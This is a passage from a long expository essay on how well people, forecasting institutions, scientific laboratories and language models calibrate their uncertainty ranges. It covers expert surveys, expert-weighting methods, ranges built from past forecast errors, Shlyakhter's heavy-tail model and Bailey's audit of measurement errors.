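The experts in that study were not answering questions from their daily work, but finance chiefs have to think about market returns when they plan investments. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of US stock returns that financial executives gave over ten years. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time, so if the errors were Normal, the ranges should have been 2.7 times as wide. The effective sample is smaller than 13,300, because everyone in a given survey was forecasting the same market and ten years contain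 only ten separate one-year returns. The period also included the 2008 crash. But currency forecasts show a similar shortfall. In a study that McKenzie and colleagues cite, experts and well-informed novices gave 90% ranges for exchange rates a day and a week ahead, which contained between 40% and 56% of the outcomes.

Economists who answer the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters have more practice with probabilities than most people. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore found in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024) that these economists were on average 53% confident in their forecasts but were right 23% of the time.

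Weather forecasters are the main exception. In two experiments by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, included in the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues, forecasters gave 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature. The ranges missed 27% of the time in one and 21% in the other, against a target of 25%. These forecasters work with probabilities every day and learn the answer the next day. However, forecasting the weather for a living doesn't guarantee good ranges. When Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein tested 28 people on temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, about 30% of the outcomes fell outside their implied 98% ranges.

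### Training and changes of format

Several experimenters tried longer courses of feedback than Alpert and Raiffa had. Schaefer and Borcherding trained 22 students over four sessions. The students stated percentiles directly and also described their knowledge as an imaginary sample (for example, "as if I had seen 6 successes in 10 cases"). Pickhardt and Wallace trained two groups for five and six rounds. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards gave no training but varied the form of the question. Some people named values for given probabilities, as in the Harvard experiments, while others gave probabilities for preset values, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people. Lichtenstein and colleagues report the share of answers outside the 98% ranges.

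| Experiment | Change | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaefer and Borcherding, percentiles | Feedback over four sessions | 39% | 12% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, imaginary sample | Feedback over four sessions | 50% | 6% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, first group | Feedback over five rounds | 32% | 20% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, second group | Feedback over six rounds | 46% | 24% |
| Seaver and colleagues | Probabilities for preset values | 34% | 5% |

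Training clearly helps, but none of these groups reached 2%, and the skill may not carry over to other tasks. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found modest benefits on several related tasks and none on two others. About a third of their subjects needed no training on some tasks. Instructions can also backfire. Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to check that their middle-half ranges captured half of the probability. Most of the students who checked made their ranges narrower, and the final ranges contained 25% of the answers.

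Changing the question looks more promising, as the sampling account would predict. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004) that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. Coverage improved when they asked for the low and high bounds in separate questions, perhaps because each question makes people search their memories again. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge divided all the possible answers into bins and asked people for the probability of each. Ranges calculated from these probabilities were much better calibrated than ranges people stated directly, and people who had used the bins also gave better ordinary ranges afterwards.

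The experimenter's choice of bins or preset values hints at where the answer lies. Using them also doesn't stop professionals from being overconfident. Staël von Holstein's participants spread probability over preset categories, and so do the economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

Another option is to widen people's ranges after they state them. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* notes that forecasters who know their ranges tend to be too narrow may already have widened them. It therefore proposes writing down the naive range first and then widening it by a factor of about 1.5, which raises coverage from 33% to 50% if errors are Normal. The method was tried only once, on the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady. The naive range of 20,000 to 100,000 yards already contained the answer, 89,214, and widening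 it on a logarithmic scale gave roughly 13,000 to 150,000. Alpert and Raiffa had warned against a blanket instruction to widen, because people and questions vary so much.

### Combining several people's ranges

An analyst can combine ranges from several experts in two ways, with very different results. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of $10 million to $20 million for a project's cost, and another gives $30 million to $40 million. Each expert allows a 5% chance that the cost will fall below their range and a 5% chance that it will fall above it.

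Averaging quantiles means averaging the low bounds and the high bounds separately. This gives a range of $20 million to $30 million, no wider than either expert's own. But the first expert gave a cost above $20 million only a 5% chance, and the second gave a cost below $30 million only a 5% chance. Each expert therefore thought the combined "90%" range had less than a 5% chance of containing the actual cost.

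Averaging probabilities means taking each possible cost and averaging the two experts' chances that the real cost will be lower. If both experts' forecasts are Normal distributions, the first gives a 10% chance of a cost below $11.1 million and the second gives practically none. The average is 5%, so $11.1 million is the lower bound. The same reasoning puts the upper bound at $38.9 million. This range is nearly three times as wide as either expert's, because the variance of the combined distribution is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance between their centres. Quantile averaging leaves out the variance between centres. The two methods differ less when the experts disagree less. If their ranges are $10 million to $20 million and $14 million to $24 million, quantile averaging gives $12 million to $22 million and probability averaging gives $11 million to $23 million.

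The extra width from averaging experts' probabilities helps when their own ranges are too narrow, and disagreement between them is often a sign that they are. But if every expert is already calibrated and they still disagree, the averaged ranges are too wide. The evidence on real judgments mostly concerns ranges that are too narrow. Saemi Park and David Budescu, in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* (2015), applied five pooling methods to ranges from earlier experiments, including Soll and Klayman's. All five reduced miscalibration to some degree. None of them can correct an error that all the experts share, just as Birge's average could not correct the shared error in pre-war measurements of the speed of light.

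### Cooke's weighting of experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have proved reliable. In his "classical model", each expert first states 5%, 50% and 95% values for perhaps ten test questions in the field whose answers the analyst knows. For a calibrated expert, 5% of the answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% above the highest. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this one. The analyst multiplies it by a score for narrowness to get the expert's weight, usually drops experts whose calibration score falls below a threshold, and takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' probabilities.

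With ten test questions, an expert with one answer outside the 90% ranges has a calibration score of about 0.68. An expert with four answers outside, two at each end, scores 0.10, and one with six outside, three at each end, scores 0.002. Before any adjustment for how narrow their ranges are, the first expert therefore gets roughly seven times the weight of the second and several hundred times that of the third. Some of this difference will be luck, because a true coverage rate is hard to judge from ten answers.

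A fair test must therefore use questions that were not used to set the weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke ran one in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), using 33 professional studies. On the questions used to set the weights, Cooke's method beat equal weighting in all but one study. They then set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the rest. Cooke's method still won in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and narrowness, a result that would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. It won because its intervals were much narrower, though its calibration on the new questions was worse than that of equal weighting.

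Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had already questioned Cooke's method in 2008. He removed one test question at a time, set the weights from the others, and found that the method beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce at least nine wins about one time in five. The later, larger test resolves much of this criticism for readers who want the best overall score, but it is less help to those who mainly want 90% ranges that contain 90% of outcomes. The method also assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will do well on the real one, which is more doubtful when the real question concerns the distant future.

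### Language models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also state ranges, and researchers can test them on far more questions than a panel of experts would tolerate. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions about numbers in the news, with outcomes between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% range. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%. If errors were Normally distributed, the best model's ranges would have needed to be 1.3 times as wide to reach 90% coverage, and the worst model's 1.9 times as wide.

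These figures are better than the 30% to 60% usual for people, but the comparison favors the models, since most of the people had to answer from memory. Some of the questions may also have been too easy. One of Qin and Andriushchenko's examples is how much climate finance developed nations had agreed to provide by 2035, which governments had already set at $300 billion a year in November 2024. Another is the death toll of an aircraft crash in June 2025. If a model could find the answer in an old article, a correct range is weak evidence that it can forecast well. With all the models pooled, coverage was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times, probably because models search more on harder questions.

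Coverage also depended on the size of the correct answer. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, where several covered less than half. McKenzie and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in students, who did worst on technology questions, where the average answer was over 27 billion.

More reasoning helped some models. On a version of the test without searching, the coverage of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a range without naming a probability, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%. Three models asked for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges gave wider ranges at the higher levels, but their coverage fell further short as the level rose. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so models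 released since the study may have closed part of the gap.

Models have come further with yes-or-no questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. Models can also be underconfident on these questions. Danny Halawi and colleagues found in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) that their system seldom gave very low probabilities and did worse than the human crowd when the crowd was nearly certain. The investment firm Bridgewater's 2025 system, the AIA Forecaster, corrects for this by pushing probabilities away from 50%. For example, squaring the odds turns a 70% forecast into 84%.

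Other systems seem to benefit from the opposite correction. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports on automated forecasters in contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Among the autumn 2025 winners, those that capped their most extreme probabilities tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.48. Capping prevents the very heavy penalty for being almost certain and wrong, but a correlation among winners doesn't prove that it caused the better scores.

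The contrast between hedged probabilities and overly narrow ranges resembles the one Hansson and colleagues found in people, and may have a similar cause. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Elliot Epstein and colleagues tested models on rough estimation problems and found that the models' 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. They suggest that models behave as if they sampled from their own distribution with the tails cut off.

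Epstein and colleagues also tested a statistical correction called conformal prediction. The analyst takes questions with known answers, measures how far each range would have to stretch to include the true answer, and finds the stretch that would have been enough for 99% of them. The analyst then applies that stretch to the ranges for new questions. Coverage rose to the stated 99%, and the interval score, which penalises both width and misses, fell by 54%, so the wider ranges were better forecasts overall.

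This kind of correction suits a language model better than a person. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that experts who suspect an analyst is adjusting their answers may start adjusting them in advance. A model with fixed weights stays the same until a new version replaces it. But the correction only works if new questions resemble the questions used to set it. On the QuantSightBench questions, stretching every range by the same factor to get 90% coverage overall would probably leave ranges for the largest numbers too narrow and make those for small numbers wider than necessary.

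## Population, energy and economic projections, 1971 to today

In 1971, W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman proposed using the errors of past economic forecasts to set the range around a new one. Their method is a simpler version of conformal prediction and needs no theory about where the errors come from.

### Ranges built from past errors

Gardner (1988) describes the procedure. An analyst fits a forecasting model to the early part of a series, forecasts the next few periods and records the errors, then adds one observation, refits the model and repeats the process until the data run out. Errors usually grow with lead time (how far ahead the forecast is), so the analyst calculates a separate range for each lead time from the errors at that lead time. An organisation that has published forecasts for years can use the errors in those forecasts instead of refitting a model.

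Suppose a forecaster has 19 past errors for economic growth one year ahead, ranging from 2.8 points too high to 1.6 points too low. Applying those errors to a new forecast of 2.0% gives a range of −0.8% to 3.6%. If the next error comes from the same source as the other 19, this range is a 90% interval, by the ranking argument used for the remembered countries in the Burma example. A 95% interval needs 39 past errors, and a 98% interval needs 99, or about a century of annual forecasts. The shortage of data is worse for longer lead times. Five-year forecasts made in successive years share four years of events, so 19 of them contain far less information than 19 that don't overlap.

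Gardner thought Williams and Goodman's procedure was so tedious that nobody seemed to have used it since 1971. The usual alternative was to calculate a range from how closely a model fitted past data. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* checked such ranges on 1,001 series from a contest between forecasting methods. About the expected share of the fitted data fell outside the ranges, but for most series, lead times and methods, a much higher share of later values did. Williams and Goodman's collection avoids this problem because its errors come from real forecasts of data not yet used to fit the model.

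Computers now do the tedious calculations, and current versions of the method differ mainly in small choices. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) uses the size of past errors and ignores their direction. For an 80% range, it finds the size that 80% of past errors stayed below, then adds that amount to the new forecast and subtracts it to get the two ends of the range. It also stops the ranges from getting narrower at longer lead times, which can otherwise happen by chance in a short record.

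### Shlyakhter's test of official projections

Many official forecasters published high and low projections instead of ranges based on past errors. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994), the Harvard physicist Alexander Shlyakhter tested two large sets of these projections, extending the kind of comparison Henrion and Fischhoff had made for physical constants.

The first set was the United Nations' 1972 projections of population in 1985, which gave high, medium and low figures for 164 countries. Shlyakhter treated the range from low to high as a 68% interval, so that half its width counted as one standard error, and calculated a normalised deviation for each country. He dropped 31 countries with extreme errors. (Another of his articles from the same year, *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, keeps only 114 countries.) Among the remaining 133, large misses were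 far more common than the Normal curve implies. Projections for the 37 industrialised countries, whose statistics are more reliable, were only slightly better.

The second set came from the *Annual Energy Outlook*, the US government's main energy forecast. Shlyakhter compared projections for 1990 from the 1983, 1985 and 1987 editions, which covered 182, 185 and 177 parts of the energy sector. The 1987 projections were somewhat more accurate than those of 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the normalised deviations were about as large. Projections for broad sectors, where one might expect individual errors to cancel, were no more reliable than those for narrow ones. Misses above and below the forecast were about equally common, so the ranges were too narrow rather than centred in the wrong place.

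### A model of wrong error bars

Shlyakhter assumed that forecasters understate the standard error by a factor that varies. If the factor were the same for all of them, the deviations would still follow a Normal curve, only a wider one, and he found that such a curve fitted measurements from nuclear and particle physics very poorly. In his model, the factor t (the true standard error divided by the stated one) is never below 1, is most often close to 1, and tails off above 1 like the right-hand half of a Normal curve with standard deviation u. If u is zero, every stated error is correct. On average, true errors are 1.8 times the stated ones when u is 1 and 3.4 times when u is 3.

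For a given t, the normalised deviation x follows a Normal curve with standard deviation t. Averaging over all values of t gives the overall distribution, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter write in this form:

p(x) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ (f(t)/t) exp(−x²/2t²) dt

f(t) = √(2/π) × (1/u) × exp(−(t − 1)²/2u²), for t above 1

A large miss can come from a badly understated error, bad luck, or both. When t is large, the 1 in f(t) matters little, and the chance of a particular combination of the two is roughly proportional to exp(−t²/2u² − x²/2t²). This is greatest when t² = u|x|, where both terms in the exponent equal |x|/2u, so the probability falls off roughly as exp(−|x|/u). Under the Normal curve, a miss of 12 stated standard errors would practically never happen. If u is 3, such a miss most likely means that the true error was about six times the stated one and the forecaster was also unlucky by two true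 standard errors.

Shlyakhter found that u near 1 fitted the physical measurements and u near 3 fitted both sets of projections. The chance of a miss beyond two stated standard errors should be about 5%, but it is 25% when u is 1 and almost half when u is 3. When u is 3, the surprise index is about 41%, close to that of Alpert and Raiffa's untrained students.

To turn u into an inflation factor, Shlyakhter gives an approximation for u of at least 1 and x of at least 3. The probability of a miss larger than x is about

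exp(−x/(0.7u + 0.6))

Setting this to 5% gives x = (0.7u + 0.6) × ln 20, which is 3.9 for u = 1 and 8.1 for u = 3. Integrating the full model numerically gives the same two figures, so the constants are sound. A Normal 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the inflation factor is 2.0 for physical measurements and 4.1 for projections. Shlyakhter and Kammen, in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, print almost the same factors, 1.9 and 4.1. As with any heavy tail, the factor rises with the nominal level. The full model gives these values:

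| Interval | Factor for u = 1 | Factor for u = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 2.2 | 5.0 |

### How far to trust a factor of four

Shlyakhter assumed that the ranges were 68% intervals, since the energy forecasters gave no probability for them. He argued that high and low figures generally represent an envelope meant to contain most outcomes. If so, 68% is lenient, because treating the ranges as 95% intervals would double every normalised deviation. But a high or low projection may only illustrate what happens if, for example, the economy grows faster. Its distance from the central projection then depends on how sensitive the model is to growth, and may have little to do with how wrong the forecast could be. This seems to have been common in the energy projections, because the high and low figures for some parts of the sector were identical, and nobody could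 have thought those forecasts certain. The test is therefore better evidence that such ranges shouldn't be used as error bars than that the forecasters misjudged their own uncertainty.

Shlyakhter made the record look better than it was by dropping 31 countries whose projections had missed by more than ten standard errors, and some by as much as 300. Shlyakhter and Kammen attribute these misses to unexpected migration, often of war refugees, and to doubtful censuses and politically motivated reporting. A bad census is a fair reason to drop a country, because the "true" value is then unreliable, but a war isn't, because wars are among the things that make populations hard to forecast. If all 31 countries had been counted, a 95% interval would have needed a factor above five.

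The energy forecasts had even larger misses. Shlyakhter left out 144 of the 544 because they were off by more than 100 standard errors, and he thought uncertainty about the energy model's inputs could not explain errors that large. Even 95% intervals 50 times as wide would have missed those outcomes. Hammitt and Shlyakhter later examined 382 of the energy forecasts and found that 67 had missed by more than ten standard errors, while the model with u = 3 predicts about ten such misses. Without those 67, the root-mean-square deviation (the square root of the average squared deviation) was 3.9, still above the 3.2 the model predicts. A factor of four therefore describes only the forecasts that remained after the largest misses were removed, and nobody can tell in advance whether a new forecast will be one of those misses.

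The forecasts also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. All three editions of the energy outlook made projections for 1990, so the similarity of their error distributions only weakly supports a general law. The original energy study, *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994), has better support for a narrower conclusion. It found that Normal distributions underestimate how often extreme outcomes occur, and that triangular distributions do worse because they give no probability to outcomes beyond their endpoints.

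Shlyakhter and Kammen's worked example shows how much a corrected range depends on the confidence level assigned to the original. The United Nations had projected that France would have 58.9 million people in 2005, with a range of 58.0 to 59.7 million. Shlyakhter and Kammen widened that range by a factor of 4.1, to 55.2 to 62.1 million. France turned out to have about 61 million people, outside the original range but inside the widened one. However, they had treated the UN range as a 95% interval, on the hopeful assumption that newer forecasts were more reliable, while their value of u came from treating older ranges as 68% intervals. Treating both the same way would have given about 52 to 65 million, nearly twice as wide.

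### Energy forecasts since 2003

In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) studied a longer record of the *Annual Energy Outlook*, covering 18 quantities such as oil prices, coal production and electricity sales. They calculated ranges using only what a forecaster could have known at the time, then scored them on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014, leaving out 2009.

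The range from the lowest to the highest of the government's own scenarios contained only 13.7% of the actual values, averaged over lead times of two to nine years. If errors were Normal and centred on the forecast, those ranges would have had to be nearly six times as wide to contain 68%. Shlyakhter's model with u = 3 predicts that a supposed 68% range will contain about 30% of outcomes, so his correction would have helped, but not enough. Kaack and colleagues note that the scenarios change only one or a few assumptions at a time and have no stated probability of containing the outcome. But the agency presented them as its way of addressing uncertainty, and readers could easily take them for error bars.

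Kaack and colleagues then compared four alternatives, using a score that rewards both calibration and sharpness across the whole forecast distribution.

| Source of the range | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Past errors, as Williams and Goodman used them | 2 |
| Past errors, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
| Normal curve as wide as the spread of past errors | 9 |
| Normal curve as wide as past changes in the quantity itself | 3 |

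Williams and Goodman's original version did worst because it relies on past bias continuing. If earlier forecasts were mostly too high, it moves the new range down. In energy, past bias predicted future bias poorly except for coal production and residential energy use. The three methods that centre the range on the new forecast performed similarly, and for 11 of the 18 quantities the second-best method scored within 3% of the best. All three did significantly better than the scenarios for most quantities.

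Kaack and colleagues publish typical past forecast errors, which are easy to turn into ranges. For oil prices five years ahead, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.577 on a logarithmic scale. A Normal 90% range therefore runs from the forecast divided by 2.6 to the forecast multiplied by 2.6, so a forecast of $60 a barrel becomes $23 to $155. Total US energy use is much steadier, with a 90% range five years ahead of only about 8% either way, so a single inflation factor for all energy forecasts would hide this difference.

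Kaack and colleagues scored the new ranges but didn't report how often outcomes fell inside them, so their study doesn't establish that a 90% range built this way contains 90% of outcomes. The test included only 11 outlooks, all from a decade in which several long trends changed. For 10 of the 18 quantities, assuming no change from the latest value beat the official forecast.

### Economic and population forecasts

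Evidence on coverage is better for economic forecasts. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) built ranges from past errors in German and US forecasts of annual figures, such as growth in a given calendar year. The ranges contained the actual figure close to as often as stated, and for the US they were clearly better than those from a survey of professional economists. The German results also show why a single typical error can't be used for forecasts made at different distances from the outcome. In one example, an 80% range for growth extends 0.35 percentage points either side of the forecast for the current year and 2 percentage points for the following year.

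The US Federal Reserve uses past forecast errors to set the error bands in its published projections. Economists David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip developed the method there, which averages the root-mean-square errors of several private and government forecasters over the previous 20 years. The Fed's charts show a range of one average error above and below the median policymaker's forecast, and that range should cover about 70% of outcomes. In 2017, Reifschneider and Tulip judged this a reasonable approximation, except for interest rates already near zero, which have little room to fall. They also found that forecasters were about equally accurate, so pooling their errors gives a larger sample with little downside.

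The United Nations no longer relies only on high and low variants for its population projections. Its newer method, which Adrian Raftery and colleagues described in 2012, uses each country's history, and that of other countries, to estimate how irregularly fertility and life expectancy change, then simulates many possible futures. Raftery and colleagues fitted the method to data from 1950 to 1990, used it to predict 1990 to 2010, and found it reasonably accurate and well calibrated. The old variants were too narrow for countries with high fertility and too wide for some countries with low fertility, mostly in Europe. Shlyakhter's single factor would have made the ranges for the second group even wider. But the newer method took future migration as given, and migration caused some of the worst errors among the countries Shlyakhter dropped.

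Forecasts of deaths are a harder test because one bad winter can change the total. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* compared methods for producing 95% ranges, using data for 23 countries from 2016 to 2018. Ranges from a standard statistical model contained 93% of annual outcomes, but 85% of those for December to February and 99% of those for September to November. The better of two methods based on past forecast errors contained 91% of annual outcomes and between 89% and 94% in every season. Its interval score was 5% better than the standard model's.

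### When the future stops resembling the past

All these methods assume that new errors will resemble old ones. In 1972 the US Department of the Interior forecast that the country would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000. As Berkeley Lab recounts, the forecast extended two decades of growth at 3.6% a year. The oil embargo came in 1973, and actual use in 2000 was 105 exajoules, which implies growth of about 1.2% a year. A range based on forecasting errors from the steady 1950s and 1960s would have given almost no warning of such a large error.

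The financial crisis of 2008 also led to large errors in economic forecasts. The Fed began publishing typical past forecast errors in 2007, after 20 years with only two mild recessions. Late that year, most of its policymakers expected unemployment to be just under 5% at the end of 2009, but it reached about 10%. In December 2019, their median forecast for unemployment at the end of 2020 was 3.5%. After the pandemic began, unemployment was 6.8% at the end of 2020, and the miss was roughly four times the typical past error.

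The number of such shocks, two in 20 years, is consistent with 90% ranges for forecasts one year ahead, which should fail in about two years out of 20. But the misses were enormous and affected growth, jobs and government borrowing at the same time. Ranges of 98% or 99% are also hard to defend, because a 20-year record contains too few shocks to establish how often they happen.

Ranges can become too wide after a shock. If 19 annual errors are 0.8 points and one is 3.3, the root-mean-square error is 1.07, a third higher than without the shock, and it stays at that level until the bad year drops out of the 20-year window. Reifschneider and Tulip found that estimates of uncertainty about economic activity were considerably larger after the financial crisis than before it. An 80% range based on the ranking of past errors, as in the G7 method, would hardly change after one bad year. It would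 be narrower in calm times but would give little indication of how bad the next shock could be.

Forecasters who have only a few past errors to learn from sometimes widen their range to cover the largest one. *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) estimates the year's total from data up to September and a model of the remaining months. In hindcasts for 2021 to 2025, the model's 68% range missed all five annual totals, even though three quarters of each year had already passed. A calibrated range would miss all five about once in 300 tries. The forecasters therefore extended each end of the 2026 range by 264 million tonnes, the furthest that any of the five totals had fallen outside its range. If 2026 is like those years, the wider range has roughly a five in six chance of containing the total.

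## Large audits of scientific measurements, 2007 to 2026

Scientific measurements give a much longer record of very large errors than economic forecasts do, because laboratories measure the same quantities repeatedly and report an error bar each time. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Earlier audits had covered a few thousand measurements at most.

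### Comparing every pair

Bailey's data include 12,380 measurements from nuclear physics, 8,469 from particle physics and 5,580 from medical trials. Another 14,097 come from interlaboratory studies, in which many laboratories measure the same sample or standard. A small set covers seven physical constants. Every quantity had at least five measurements.

For each quantity, Bailey took every pair of measurements and divided the difference between them by their combined stated error. For example, 100 ± 3 and 110 ± 4 differ by 10, and their combined error is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so they are two standard errors apart. This method doesn't require knowing the true value, and it allows for error in both measurements. Like the Birge ratio, it misses any error that the measurements share, so the audit gives only a lower bound on how much stated errors fall short.

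Large disagreements were far more common than a Normal distribution implies. Under that distribution, 1 in 1.7 million differences would exceed five standard errors. In particle physics, about 1 in 42 (2.4%) did, and in the interlaboratory studies, 12% did.

Bailey found that Student-t curves fitted the differences much better than Normal ones. A t curve is also bell-shaped, but it has two parameters, σ and ν. The first sets the width of the central part and would be 1 if ordinary errors were stated correctly. The second sets how heavy the tails are, with smaller values giving heavier tails and very large values giving a Normal curve. The chance of a difference beyond some large distance is roughly proportional to 1 divided by that distance to the power ν, so with ν = 2, doubling the distance divides the chance by about four. Under the Normal curve, doubling the distance from three to six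 standard errors divides the chance by more than a million.

The fitted ν was 3.3 for medicine, 2.8 for particle physics, 2.0 for nuclear physics, 1.8 for the constants and 1.6 for interlaboratory studies. The fitted σ was between 0.9 and 1.2 in every group except the interlaboratory studies, where it was 1.6. Scientists therefore judged the size of their ordinary errors fairly well but mostly failed to allow for the rare large ones.

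### Inflation factors at different levels

The inflation factor for 95% intervals is the distance that actually held 95% of differences divided by 1.96, the corresponding distance for a Normal curve. The table also gives factors for 50% and 99% intervals, calculated from the fitted curves.

| Data | Standard errors that hold 95% of differences | Factor at 50% | Factor at 95% | Factor at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
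| Interlaboratory studies | 9.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 9 |
| Physical constants | 7.2 | 1.1 | 3.7 | over 3.9 |
| Nuclear physics | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Medical research | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Stable particles | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Stable particles are a subset of the particle data and are often easier to study. For the constants, the fitted curve underestimates the observed tail, so the last figure is a lower limit based on the 2.9% of differences that exceeded ten standard errors.

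No single multiplier can correct a Normal curve at every level. If an analyst multiplies all the stated errors in interlaboratory studies by 4.6, which is right for 95% intervals, the 50% intervals will be much too wide, holding about 78% of differences. The 99% intervals will miss about 3%, three times as many as they should. Reading each interval off the t curve works better. In nuclear physics, a 50% interval then extends 0.7 stated standard errors each way, a 95% interval 3.9 and a 99% interval 9.0.

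These factors describe the difference between two measurements. A single measurement needs slightly less widening, because the usual rule for combining two errors understates the combined error when tails are heavy. Bailey used the pairs to estimate the likely errors of individual measurements. Those estimates imply a 95% factor of about 1.7 in nuclear physics, particle physics and medicine, and about 4 in interlaboratory studies.

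### Where the heavy tails come from

Understating every error by the same factor would widen the Normal curve but wouldn't produce the heavy tails. Selective publication can't produce them either, because if errors were Normal, journals would have to reject millions of studies for each false five-standard-error result they printed. Old, careless work isn't the main cause, since the interlaboratory data had the heaviest tails of all, and 93% of them were less than 16 years old.

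Bailey suggests that the tails come from faults that escape a laboratory's checks. Researchers repeat a measurement under changed conditions and look for disagreement, which is more likely to reveal a large fault than a small one. But if they make only a few independent checks, they sometimes miss even a large fault. In Bailey's model, ν roughly equals the number of independent measurements used as checks, if the frequency of faults is inversely proportional to their size. A ν of 2 or 3 therefore implies only two or three independent checks. A team may run dozens of tests, but few are independent because they usually share people, equipment and theory.

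Some measurement faults last for years. A ring that positioned radioactive samples at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) slipped slowly for 35 years and distorted several measured half-lives. A German team published a value for the strength of gravity that was 50 standard errors from the accepted one, then took eight years to find the cause.

The shape of the tail also depends on which data an auditor keeps. In 2007, the physicist M. Jeng compared 53,322 pairs of particle measurements in nearly the same way and found a tail that fell off exponentially, as in Shlyakhter's model. But Jeng had dropped the 20% of the data that disagreed most. Shlyakhter also removed the largest misses, so his factors are probably too small at very high confidence levels.

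### When nobody knows the expected answer

Birge thought that physicists measuring the speed of light stopped looking for faults once they got close to the accepted figure. Laboratories in an interlaboratory study can't do this, because they know neither the expected value nor each other's results. Their much larger disagreements might therefore show what errors look like when researchers don't know what value to expect, and suggest that agreement in other fields is partly artificial.

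Bailey found some direct evidence that recent results influence experimenters. In physics, two measurements published close together in time agreed better than two published far apart, though shared methods could also explain this. Bailey found no such pattern in the medical data.

However, the type of measurement matters at least as much as whether the answer is hidden. Bailey separated out formal comparisons between national laboratories, which are blind in the same way. His fitted curves imply these 95% factors:

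| Laboratories | Physical standards, such as mass and length | Chemical analyses, such as mercury in salmon |
|---|---|---|
| All in the formal comparisons | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Six that took part most often | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The six leading laboratories stated their errors almost perfectly for physical standards but badly for chemical analyses. Much of the poor result for interlaboratory studies therefore comes from chemistry and less experienced laboratories, and some comes from blunders. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 becquerels per kilogram, with a stated error of 0.82, when the true figure was about 31.

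The good result for physical standards also needs some caution, because the leading laboratories share methods and compare results regularly, so they can agree with each other and still all be wrong. In one comparison, the organisers left out one quantity because some laboratories had reported "incorrect results".

### Dark uncertainty and Newton's constant

Statisticians call the missing error dark uncertainty, because it shows up only when independent results differ by more than their stated errors can explain. The best-known case is Newton's constant G, which sets the strength of gravity. Excluding G raises the fitted ν for Bailey's constants from 1.8 to 3.2.

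*CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), the latest report of the international committee responsible for these values, lists 16 measurements of the gravitational constant, G. They range from 6.67191 to 6.67559, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². One from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), published in 2014, is 7.75 times its stated error above the average, and one from the JILA laboratory in Colorado is 6.80 times its stated error below. The committee multiplied every stated error by 3.9, just enough to bring each measurement within two enlarged errors of the average, and recommended 6.67430 ± 0.00015.

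Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value*, object that this rule is too strict. Even if 16 laboratories all state their errors correctly, there is a 53% chance that at least one result will be more than two standard errors off. Merkatas and colleagues estimate that the best multiplier for the stated errors is 3.5, with a 95% range from 2.2 to 4.6. Sixteen measurements made over nearly 40 years are therefore not enough to tell whether the errors should be doubled or quadrupled.

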